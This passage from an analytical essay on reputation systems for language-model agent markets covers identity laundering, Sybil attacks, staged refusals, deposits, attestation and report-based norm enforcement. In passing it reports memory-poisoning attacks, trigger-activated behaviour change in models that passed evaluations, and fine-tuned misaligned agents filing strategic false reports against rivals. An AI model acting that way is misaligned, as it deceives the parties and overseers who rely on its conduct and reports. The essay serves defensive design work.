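*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes several ways to separate an agent's reputation from its conduct. The table lists the four that matter most here. The last column follows from stern judging and isn't in the paper.

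| Route | How it works | What it gains under stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Config-swap laundering | The operator replaces the model, prompt or tools behind a trusted name | A good label that lasts until the next act |
| Clean-slate laundering | The operator drops a name in bad standing and starts again under a new one | Whatever label newcomers get |
| Fork laundering | Someone copies a trusted agent, alters the copy and runs it under another name | Whatever label newcomers get |
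| Speed washing | An agent builds a record on many small jobs, then cheats on a large one | No more than one small job would |

Swaps are easy and often innocent, since cloud providers routinely update the models behind their services without notice. Xiong and colleagues explain that each identity under ERC-8004 is a transferable token with a registration file that can change later. An operator could therefore sell a name together with its record. Outsiders can also tamper with an agent. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time.

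Clients can't detect a swap by asking the agent about itself. According to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent can keep restating the same identity after its software and commitments have changed. Checking its credentials isn't enough either. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a decentralised identifier, a name that doesn't depend on a central authority, but Hu and colleagues object that such schemes verify the name but not the model and prompt behind it.

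If all acts are about the same size, though, under stern judging the new owner of a trusted name gains only about one act of help, worth 5 in the usual example. Average ratings are much easier to exploit. Even with capped ratings, a new owner of the most-rated name on ERC-8004 could cheat 170 clients before its average fell below 90.

Fork laundering works only if others trust the copy because it behaves like the original. If a registry attaches labels to names, that resemblance doesn't improve the copy's standing. Speed washing exploits systems that reward a long record, which an agent can build in hours. Under stern judging, standing depends only on the latest act, so an agent can cheat after one small job without first building a long record.

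### Can these agents have a reputation at all?

Hu and colleagues go further and argue that reputation can't work for language-model agents, even with better registries. People use reputation to predict how a partner will behave and to punish bad conduct. Hu and colleagues argue that both uses require a partner who persists, remembers and suffers from a bad name. Humans meet these conditions because they have bodies.

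They say that four features of language-model agents break the conditions:

- **Modular assemblage:** an agent is a collection of parts, such as a model, a prompt, tools and a memory, and its operator can replace any of them.
- **Persona fluidity:** its character is a role that a prompt can change and that drifts with use.
- **Detachable memory:** its model doesn't change when the agent suffers a penalty, and its operator can erase any external memory.
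- **Trivial fungibility:** anyone who runs it can copy or replace it in seconds.

The table matches these features to the eight conditions. The last column gives what could meet each condition under stern judging.

| Condition for reputation | Features said to break it | What could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Modular assemblage, fungibility | A name tied to an operator |
| Behavioural continuity | Persona fluidity, modular assemblage | Needed to predict conduct, less so to reward it |
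| Repeated interaction | Persona fluidity, modular assemblage | An operator that stays in the market |
| Memory | Detachable memory, fungibility | The registry |
| Observable behaviour | Persona fluidity, modular assemblage | A record of acts |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Detachable memory, fungibility | The operator's income, or the agent's own goals |
| Costly identity | Modular assemblage, fungibility | Poor treatment of newcomers, or a limit on names |
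| Social learning | Detachable memory, fungibility | Operators that read the record |

The argument is strongest where reputation has to predict conduct. A client that pays in advance wants to know what the agent will do next, and a record earned with last month's model and prompt may not predict that well. Hu and colleagues cite research in which therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster. They also cite models that behaved well in evaluations but changed their behavior when a trigger appeared.

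Stern judging depends much less on prediction. In the donation game, a donor helps a good recipient because helping earns the donor a good label. What the recipient does afterwards makes no difference to the donor. The rule works only if a bad label on an agent's name hurts somebody who can change how the agent behaves.

A sanction also doesn't have to hurt to be effective. Hu and colleagues suppose that it does, citing brain studies in which social exclusion activates a region involved in physical pain. But the evolutionary models contain no feelings, only agents that copy whoever earns more. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a similar point about the law in *How to Count AIs*. A competent agent will avoid an act if the penalty would set back its goals on balance, whether or not it is conscious.

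The gossip experiments described earlier support this, because DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini responded to incentives without retraining. Hu and colleagues object that a lesson in an agent's context is lost when the context resets, but an operator can put the rule in every prompt. The agent then has to predict the consequences of a bad label without having received one.

Hu and colleagues accept that reputation worked in RepuNet, where agents kept stable names and configurations and faced no attackers. So the disagreement is about whether an open network can provide similar conditions. I think the operator is the most promising source of them.

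### When the operator bears the loss

An agent's operator persists when the agent's context resets. If the agent gets a bad label and others refuse to help it, the operator loses that help and can respond by changing the prompt or the model, so it doesn't matter much that the model itself has learned nothing.

Hu and colleagues reply that this works only while someone can identify the operator. They distinguish three levels. At the first, a known operator runs the agent and can bear the consequences. At the second, agents delegate to other agents until the human who takes the blame understands and controls little of what happened. At the third, nobody is in charge, for example because one agent launched another or an owner abandoned an agent that is still running. They expect the web to move towards the second and third levels.

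Long chains of delegation seem manageable, because a registry could hold the agent that accepted the request responsible for everything done on its behalf. The agent's operator would then have a reason to choose subcontractors carefully, even without understanding each step they take.

Companies are a useful comparison because they have reputations but no bodies. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation rests on humans, since shareholders lose money and executives can face prosecution. But an agent's reputation also rests on humans if its operator loses money. *Position* (2025), which is otherwise sceptical about treating language-model agents as normal agents, attributes a corporation's persistence to reliable legal practices. Institutions can build this kind of persistence.

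In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan writes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find and replace. AI agents sometimes act without such a person.

Arbel and colleagues add that even when an agent has an operator, punishing the operator is often not enough. The operator may be abroad, insolvent or hard to find, and even a careful one can't foresee everything its agent will do. They compare this to a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart when an employee went on a killing spree.

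Other agents can refuse help without locating the operator or proving negligence, and their refusals reduce its income wherever it is. But refusals take away only future help, so they don't deter an operator that plans to leave the market, and they don't compensate the agents it cheated.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. Each of its acts would carry a digital certificate traceable to the owners. A registry could then label the company, which would be more durable than a model or a prompt. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill for companies run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

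An agent with no owner still has to pay for its computing, so if others refuse to deal with it, it must either behave better or eventually run out of money. Hu and colleagues' claim that there is no one to punish in this case therefore seems hasty. The agent could escape by changing its name, but an agent with an owner could do the same, so how hard it is to get a new name matters more than whether there is a person behind the agent.

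### What free names cost

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and decide simultaneously whether to cooperate. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. The payoffs are those of two donation games played together, one in each direction, with b = 2 and c = 1.

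For players who can't change names, Friedman and Resnick propose a strategy of cooperating with newcomers and with anyone who followed the strategy in the last round, and defecting against everyone else. A player must therefore defect against a deviator to count as having followed the strategy. This is stern judging with newcomers labelled good, published five years before the rule got its name.

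The strategy works well when players can't change their names. A player that wrongly defects gains 1, then loses 2 in the next round if it is still playing. If α is the share of players that leave each round, the strategy is therefore stable as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, which means that no more than half the players leave each round. The strategy fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

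The players could instead agree to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone defects. This deters defection even when players can easily take new names, but a single mistake ends all cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick's more practical solution is to make newcomers pay dues. An established player sometimes defects against a newcomer, and the newcomer cooperates anyway. After one such round the newcomer counts as established. In a large population with few mistakes, established players have to defect against newcomers with probability

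1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players defect against newcomers 58% of the time, and the average payoff is about 0.95.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment at first. Honest newcomers have to accept it too because nobody can tell them from cheats who have come back under new names. Entry fees, or names that each person can obtain only once, could replace this treatment.

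Free names rule out a fully trusting society, but in this example they reduce the benefit of cooperation by only about 5%. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they at one point describe this paper as proving that cooperation "collapses" when names are free.

Feldman and Chuang (2005) are more pessimistic in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their version of the donation game, discriminators help strangers with probability p, while "whitewashers" never help and change names after every act. In the main case, discriminators can win only if p is below one half. Once the whitewashers are gone, the population earns only a fraction p of what it would earn under full cooperation.

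But their discriminators use image scoring, so refusing a whitewasher lowers the refuser's score. Under stern judging, the refusal doesn't hurt the refuser's standing if newcomers are labeled bad, so the limit of one half may not apply.

### Which label should a newcomer get?

If newcomers start with a good label, a defector can change its name whenever its label turns bad and always be in good standing when it asks for help. With b = 5, c = 1 and 1% errors, it earns 4.95 per partner, compared with a discriminator's 3.88. To remove this advantage, a new name would have to cost slightly more than an act of help. Agent names are already plentiful. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

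If newcomers start with a bad label, an agent with a bad label gains nothing by taking a new name, so free names do no harm. But this rule hurts genuine newcomers. Other agents earn a good label by refusing them and a bad one by helping them, so potential partners have a reason to refuse a newcomer beyond its lack of a record. In the version of Friedman and Resnick's game without mistakes, stern judging with this starting label would give an average payoff of 1 − α, where α is the share of players who leave each round, or 0.90 if a tenth leave. The loss is about twice as large as with the smallest workable dues.

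A newcomer can earn a good label by helping an agent in good standing. In a market, though, a new provider may wait a long time for the chance, and so may a provider in bad standing.

Two newcomers can also earn good labels by refusing to help each other, because stern judging gives a good label to anyone who refuses a bad recipient. An operator with two new names could therefore gain good standing without helping anyone. The four leading-eight rules that keep a bad donor bad after such a refusal would close this loophole.

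One compromise, suggested by Friedman and Resnick's dues, is to treat newcomers as bad only some of the time. A defector that changes its name after each refusal saves c, then asks for help once, on average, before its next turn to help. If others treat it as bad with probability q, it loses qb on average. Ignoring errors, q must therefore be at least c/b to make changing names unprofitable, or one fifth in the usual example. At that minimum, honest newcomers would get help four-fifths of the time.

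Donors and observers would have to agree on when a newcomer counts as bad, or they would disagree about whether helping it was right. To settle this, Friedman and Resnick use a random signal that everyone sees at the start of each round. Giving a permanent bad label to one new name in five would not work, because an operator could discard the bad names and keep the good ones.

### A small favour after a large betrayal

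Even a perfect system of names leaves another way to escape a bad standing. Suppose an agent takes payment in advance for a job that would cost it 100 and then doesn't do the work. It gets a bad label but later regains a good one by doing a job that costs it 1. It has profited unless it lost more than 99 in refused help while its label was bad. With b at 5, that would take 20 refused requests.

The table compares this with the donation game, where every act of help costs the same. The comparison leaves out errors and has the agent ask for help once before it can redeem itself, which is the average in the donation game.

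| | Equal stakes | Unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the betrayal | 1 | 100 |
| Cost of the act that restores a good label | 1 | 1 |
| Help lost in the meantime | 5 | 5 |
| Profit from the betrayal | −5 | 94 |

If the agent would have done the small job anyway, the profit is higher by 1 in both columns.

With equal stakes, quick forgiveness is safe because a betrayal saves an agent at most c, while even one refused request loses it b. Quick forgiveness also repairs errors. With unequal stakes, an agent can steal a large payment and restore its standing with one small favour.

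An operator can make the problem worse by running a thousand copies of an agent under one name. All of them can take payment and do nothing before the registry records the first complaint. If each job would have cost 1 to do, the operator saves 1,000, and a single good job afterwards still restores the name's good standing.

A valuable reputation doesn't necessarily prevent such betrayals. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a provider whose reputation determines how much business clients entrust to it. In each period, the provider can work honestly for a fee, or steal part of what clients entrust to it and continue with a damaged reputation or a new name. A better reputation increases both the amount it could steal and the fees it would lose by stealing.

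For example, suppose the fee is 5% of the business, the provider could steal all of it, and its reputation hardly changes from one period to the next. One theft is then worth 20 periods of fees. If the provider values its future fees at less than 20 times the current period's fees, each improvement in its reputation makes stealing more tempting.

Gatta and colleagues show that, other things equal, betrayal becomes more attractive the more of its reputation an agent keeps afterward. Under stern judging, one good act restores an agent's whole reputation. Zhang and colleagues point out that a registry's reputation scores don't limit how much a client can lose in a single payment.

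The obvious remedy is to make a good label slower to regain, but this also penalizes honest agents who are labeled bad by mistake. Suppose the registry required n good acts of ordinary size before restoring a good label. With b at 5 and a 1% error rate, n would have to be about 31 to deter a betrayal that saves 100. Errors alone would then keep about a third of discriminators in bad standing at any time. The required n is well above 20 because honest agents would spend so much time in bad standing that a good label would be worth less to them.

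A long probation would also work poorly for software, because an operator can fix a faulty agent in an afternoon. The agent's partners would then have to keep refusing a program that now works.

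## Which defences would let the rule work?

Verifying who operates each agent comes closest to making stern judging safe on an open network, though no single defence is enough. If a registry knows which agents share an operator, it can ignore their dealings with one another, which stops the simplest staged refusals. The other defences screen evidence, make cheating more expensive or limit what a cheat can take, and some would work just as well without stern judging.

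| Defence | What it does for stern judging | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of payment | Screens out some invented help | Refusals, which involve no payment |
| Deposits | Make a fresh start expensive | Staged refusals that reuse one puppet |
| Operator-bound identity | Exposes dealings within one operator's agents | Collusion between operators |
| Attestation | Reveals some changes of software | Whether the software behaves well |
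| AgentValve | Replaces the label with a spending limit | Repeated losses over time |
| Reliability scores for reporters | Discount habitual false accusers | True reports of staged acts |

### Proof of payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every piece of feedback refer to an interaction others can verify, such as a settled payment. The registry would have to check the payment itself, which it doesn't do now. If that is impractical at first, its default summary could at least count backed and unbacked feedback separately. The researchers also want influence to cost more as the stakes rise, for example by weighting each review by the amount paid.

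An operator can still pay its own puppet and keep the money, minus a fee. Anduin, the rating system that Ramji and colleagues built from payment records, makes this harder. It rates providers using customers who share a provider with the buyer, and the size of their payments limits how much trust they can pass on, so a puppet customer has to spend real money at a provider the buyer already uses. If the attacker controls none of those providers, spending m dollars at them can't raise a fake provider's rating above m, however many puppets it creates.

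The ratings also help predict which provider a buyer will choose next. The best version ranked that provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. But attacking one rich buyer is cheap. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could get a fake provider to the top of its list for $291. Payments also don't show whether a buyer was satisfied. About half of all buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, and a buyer that was cheated once has the same payment record as one that needed the service once.

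None of this can certify a refusal, because a refusal involves no payment. A registry could make clients pay in advance and treat a refund as a refusal, but a puppet could also pay and get its money back.

A better defence would be to charge an agent a fee whenever it wants credit, in the form of a good label, for refusing a bad recipient. In the usual example with 1% errors, a defector that stages a refusal after every real refusal earns about 1.02 more per partner than a discriminator. The defector needs the credit about once per turn, while a discriminator meets a bad recipient only about once in 50 turns. A fee of about 1.04 would therefore cancel the defector's advantage and cost the discriminator only 0.02 per partner. The fee would have to rise with c, and it couldn't go to the recipient, which might be an agent the defector controls. Attackers could also run up an honest agent's fees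 by sending it requests from bad agents, so agents should be free to decline the credit and keep their existing label.

### Deposits

A deposit gives an agent something to lose besides its reputation. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing agent economies, gives a formula for how large the deposit would have to be.

The deposit is roughly the value at risk, divided by the chance of catching a cheat and by the share of the deposit a cheat forfeits, then tripled as a safety margin. In the moderate scenario, a high-risk task requires $376,259. An honest agent gets the deposit back but can't use the money until then. Even a deposit of about $324,000 costs some $89 a day in lost returns, so only operators with cheap capital could take such tasks, unless smaller ones pooled their deposits. Gatta and colleagues find the same trade-off in their model, where a larger stake makes theft less tempting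 but honest work more expensive.

A deposit could deter the agent that steals 100 and then restores its label with a small favour. If every theft were detected and cost the thief the whole deposit, a deposit of 100 would be enough. If only half of thefts were detected, the deposit would need to be about 200. But a registry that can prove theft reliably enough to seize a deposit could usually hold the payment in escrow instead. The label would then matter little, so for large jobs deposits mostly replace stern judging.

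The deposit on a new name could be much smaller. If newcomers start with a good label, slightly more than the cost of one act of help would be enough, provided the operator got the deposit back only by closing the name while its label was good. Prompt forgiveness helps honest agents recover the deposit, because an agent with an undeserved bad label can regain a good one with one good act before closing. But a defector could also regain a good label by staging a refusal.

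Deposits are generally weak against staged refusals. The puppet has to stay in bad standing, so its operator can't reclaim the deposit, but the defector can refuse the same puppet thousands of times. Even a deposit of 100 would pay for itself after about 98 staged refusals. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but point out that an operator could still replace the software behind a name.

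### Identities tied to an operator

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent's acts and the human behind them "thin identity", and compare it to banks' customer checks. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that companies selling identity systems for agents already treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. These companies register each agent and bind it cryptographically to a verified person or organisation. In November 2025, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale, given their cost and the ways around them.

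This defence protects stern judging in particular because it shows when both agents in a staged refusal have the same operator, the only fact missing from the record. A registry with that information can disregard the refusal. Xiong and colleagues propose a similar defence for reviews, limiting the influence of each operator or group of accounts that share a source of funds.

The registry has to show which agents share an operator, but it doesn't have to identify the operator. An identity provider could check each operator's documents and give the registry a single code for all of that operator's agents. This would hide operators' identities from the public, though the provider would still hold their names.

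Two operators could still collude if each kept a puppet with a bad reputation for the other's defector to refuse. A registry could credit an agent only once for refusing the same bad agent, so each staged refusal would need a new puppet. Collusion would then take more resources and be easier to spot, but it would still be possible.

Knowing who operates each agent also makes it harder to escape a bad label by discarding a name. Suppose a registry gave an operator's new agents a bad label whenever any of that operator's existing agents had one. With a 1% error rate, an honest operator with 100 agents would have at least one in bad standing about 86% of the time, so its new agents would usually start with a bad label. It would be fairer to pass on only the label of the name that the new agent replaces.

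### Checking what software is running

Hu and colleagues suggest binding an agent's identity to its model, prompt, tools and memory, and resetting its reputation whenever any of these changes. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a basic check. Before each run, a monitor compares the agent's model, tools and a hash of its prompt (a short code computed from the text) with the approved versions. If anything differs, the agent doesn't run. The checks ran in the same process as everything else, so the simulation doesn't show how an outsider could verify them.

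Remote attestation is meant to solve that problem. The agent's program runs in a protected part of a computer, and the hardware or cloud provider signs a statement identifying the loaded program. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* to prove that an agent's answer had passed through a particular safety filter. The program also puts a hash of the request and answer into the signed statement. In simulated attacks, users could detect every altered filter, statement and answer. The protected setup made filtering and answering 25% to 38% slower, and renting a suitable machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of about $0.01.

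The proof covers only the filter. Developers want to keep their agents private, so the program loads the agent as a secret input after the hardware takes its measurement. An operator could therefore replace the agent and still produce a valid proof. The filter can also make mistakes or be jailbroken, which is why Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as a guarantee of safety.

Other checks are incomplete too. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that an agent running on attested hardware can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. Most agents use models hosted in the cloud, where hardware attestation is usually unavailable. An auditor can instead rerun the model on recorded inputs and compare the outputs, but this shows only that the declared model probably ran. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another method, SVIP, which aims to verify that a specific model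 produced a specific output.

Resetting reputations after every change could also backfire under stern judging. If newcomers start with a good label, a defector can erase a bad one by changing a word in its prompt. If they start with a bad label, honest operators lose their agents' good labels through routine maintenance. With an update after one act in ten, on average, the share of discriminators in good standing would fall from 98% to 88%. A better rule would let a change cancel a good label but never a bad one, and ignore changes too small to matter. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which changes matter is an open problem.

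Attestation may be more useful for verifying judgements. It could give observers the evidence they need to judge a donor by what it believed. A donor could run its lookup in attested software and attach the signed result to its refusal, proving that the registry had listed the recipient as bad. The registry could also prove that it had applied stern judging to the acts it received. Neither proof would show that those acts were genuine.

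### Limiting losses with AgentValve

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed AgentValve, which limits how much money agents can risk on untrustworthy providers. It represents trust as a network of one-way links, each with a finite capacity. An agent can pay a stranger only if a chain of links, or several chains together, has enough free capacity for the whole amount. The payment goes through immediately, and the system reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback.

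Suppose two links lead from honest agents to an attacker's group of agents, one from A and one from C, each with a capacity of 10. Inside the group, the attacker has created links with capacities of 1,000.

| Event | Free on A's link | Free on C's link |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| A pays the first puppet 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C pays the second puppet 10 | 4 | 0 |
| A tries to pay a third puppet 5 | 4 (payment rejected) | 0 |

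Every chain from an honest agent to a puppet has to use one of these two links. The two links form a cut, and at most 20 can be at risk across it at any time. More puppets, or bigger links between them, only add capacity behind the cut, so the payment of 5 would fail even if the attacker had a million puppets.

If A and C both report that they got nothing, the system permanently removes the capacity they used, so the attacker can take at most 4 more. If the first puppet did good work and A reports it, A's 6 units become free again and A gains a new direct link of 6 to that puppet, which brings the cut's capacity to 26. An attacker can enlarge the amount at risk only by earning good feedback from honest agents or by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the capacity it gains.

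Zhang and colleagues tested the limit by attaching up to 10,000 Sybil identities to chosen groups in a network derived from Ethereum transactions. The network had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. With 10,000 identities, systems that counted positive reviews or added up reported payments would have allowed 10,000 times the original exposure. Under AgentValve, the exposure didn't change. The proof already guarantees this, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

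A malicious buyer can also attack honest agents by paying through their links and then falsely complaining to destroy the links' capacity. It first needs a link into the honest group, which it can get only by paying honest agents and approving of their work. AgentValve limits each chain to H links, so every dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between them. If H is 6, payments of $10 could destroy at most $50 of capacity. The limit counts gross payments, so an attacker that got refunds could do the same damage for less.

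The limit of 20 in the example caps losses at any one moment, not over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system frees the capacity and the attacker can steal again. Attackers can also tie up capacity by repeatedly making payments and withholding feedback. The network also grows from a set of starting agents that everyone has to trust.

Strangers may find it hard to use. On the Ethereum network, 44% of test payments could not be made through a chain of any length, because the links were too small. The reported cost of $0.04 to $0.21 per payment applies to a buyer with a direct link to the provider, usually from an earlier purchase. At the same prices, a payment through a chain of eight links would cost about $0.11 to $0.56. Even $0.04 is four times the median payment of $0.01 that Ramji and colleagues found.

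AgentValve replaces stern judging for payments, since it doesn't take into account whether a refusal was justified. But the two could work together. A good label deters cheating only on small jobs (below about 4.85 in the usual example). If clients never risked more than that on a label alone, an agent couldn't profit by stealing a large payment and then doing a small favour.

### When misaligned agents report their rivals

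Defences that rely on agents' reports also have to cope with liars. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put language-model agents in three competitive settings: marketing products on social media, competing as chatbots and fishing from a shared lake. Each setting had rules, and agents could report violations. Half the agents in each group were bad actors. Some had been fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings, and others had prompts that told them to win by any means or, in stronger versions, to abuse the reporting system.

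At first, any report permanently removed the agent it named. The fine-tuned bad actors broke the rules more often than the good agents, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports against competitors. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake setting, the same models mostly told the truth, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too. The false reporting therefore seems to have been strategic, though nobody had trained the models to do it.

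Ye and Steinhardt then compared this system with four others. The table gives their score for how well each system removed bad agents while sparing good ones, where 1 is no better than chance. The middle columns are for fine-tuned bad actors, and the last column gives the lowest score across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor.

| System | Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest |
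|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Remove the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | Remove the target if a small model confirms the violation | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | The same, but remove the reporter if it doesn't | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | Weigh reports by the reporter's reliability before checking | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

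EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 cases. Backfire did very well against agents explicitly told to abuse reports, because their false reports exposed them, but it also removed good agents for honest mistakes.

In RepVote, a reporter with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reliability of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f). A new agent starts at 2/3, just enough for its report to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces f with 3f(f + 1)/2, so each false report counts for more than the last. To get back to 2/3 after one, two or ten false reports, an agent needs 2, 4 or 20 confirmed reports under RepVote, and 6, 18 or 330 under EscRepVote. An agent that files 300 reports can include about 100 false ones under RepVote without dropping below 2/3, but only about ten under EscRepVote.

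These scores would protect stern judging from habitual false accusers. Because the platform keeps one score per reporter, they needn't cause agents to form differing opinions. They wouldn't expose staged refusals, because honest reporters would confirm them. They also require identities that are hard to replace, since a liar with a new name would start again with a score of 2/3. The experiments didn't test this because they used a fixed set of agents.

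### Personal trust or a shared record?

Anduin and AgentValve resist Sybil identities by starting from each buyer's own connections, which brings back differences of opinion between agents. If agents treated a recipient as good whenever AgentValve would let them pay it, they would often disagree. In one test on the Ethereum network, with at most six links per chain and four chains per payment, 41% of payments went through. If two agents' results were independent, they would agree about a recipient only 52% of the time. Actual agreement would probably be higher, since some providers are better connected than others, but stern judging works well only when agents agree almost completely.

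A registry could avoid the problem by measuring everyone's trust from the same starting agents and publishing one label for each agent. But if it scored each agent separately, it would lose AgentValve's protection. In the example with two links of 10, each puppet on its own could receive up to 20 from the honest side, so if the registry called an agent good whenever it could receive at least 10, all 10,000 puppets would pass. AgentValve prevents this by using up capacity with each payment, while a label would stay good however many agents relied on it.

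The registry would have to reserve capacity for labels too. If each good label took up 10 units, the attacker could have at most two agents in good standing at once. This would stop a flood of puppets without creating private opinions, but it would give the starting agents a great deal of power. It still wouldn't stop staged refusals, which need only one agent in good standing and one in bad standing.

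### Deterrence or forgiveness?

Escalating penalties conflict with stern judging's prompt forgiveness. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, the reliability of any agent that continues to make false reports at a fixed rate eventually falls towards zero. They present this as a strength, because no mixture of true and false reports can keep a liar's score up. But the formula doesn't distinguish lies from honest mistakes. An agent's reliability would drop below 2/3 after about 3,200 reports if it is wrong 1% of the time, and after about 107 if it is wrong 5% of the time. The experiments lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this to matter much.

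Applying the same idea to donors' labels would do more harm. Suppose an agent needed one good act to recover from its first bad label, two from its second, and so on. At a 1% error rate, a discriminator in good standing gets an undeserved bad label about once in 50 acts. By its 50th bad label, it would need 50 good acts to recover, which is about the usual gap between errors, and later recoveries would take even longer. Honest agents that stayed in the market would eventually be in bad standing most of the time, and other discriminators would refuse to help them.

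Old offences could expire. If only bad labels from the last 100 acts counted, an honest agent would usually need two or three good acts to recover, while a frequent defector would need many more. Another option is to escalate penalties only for false reports and keep forgiving donors promptly. Neither option would deter an agent that behaves well for years and then steals one large payment, because that theft would count as a first offence.
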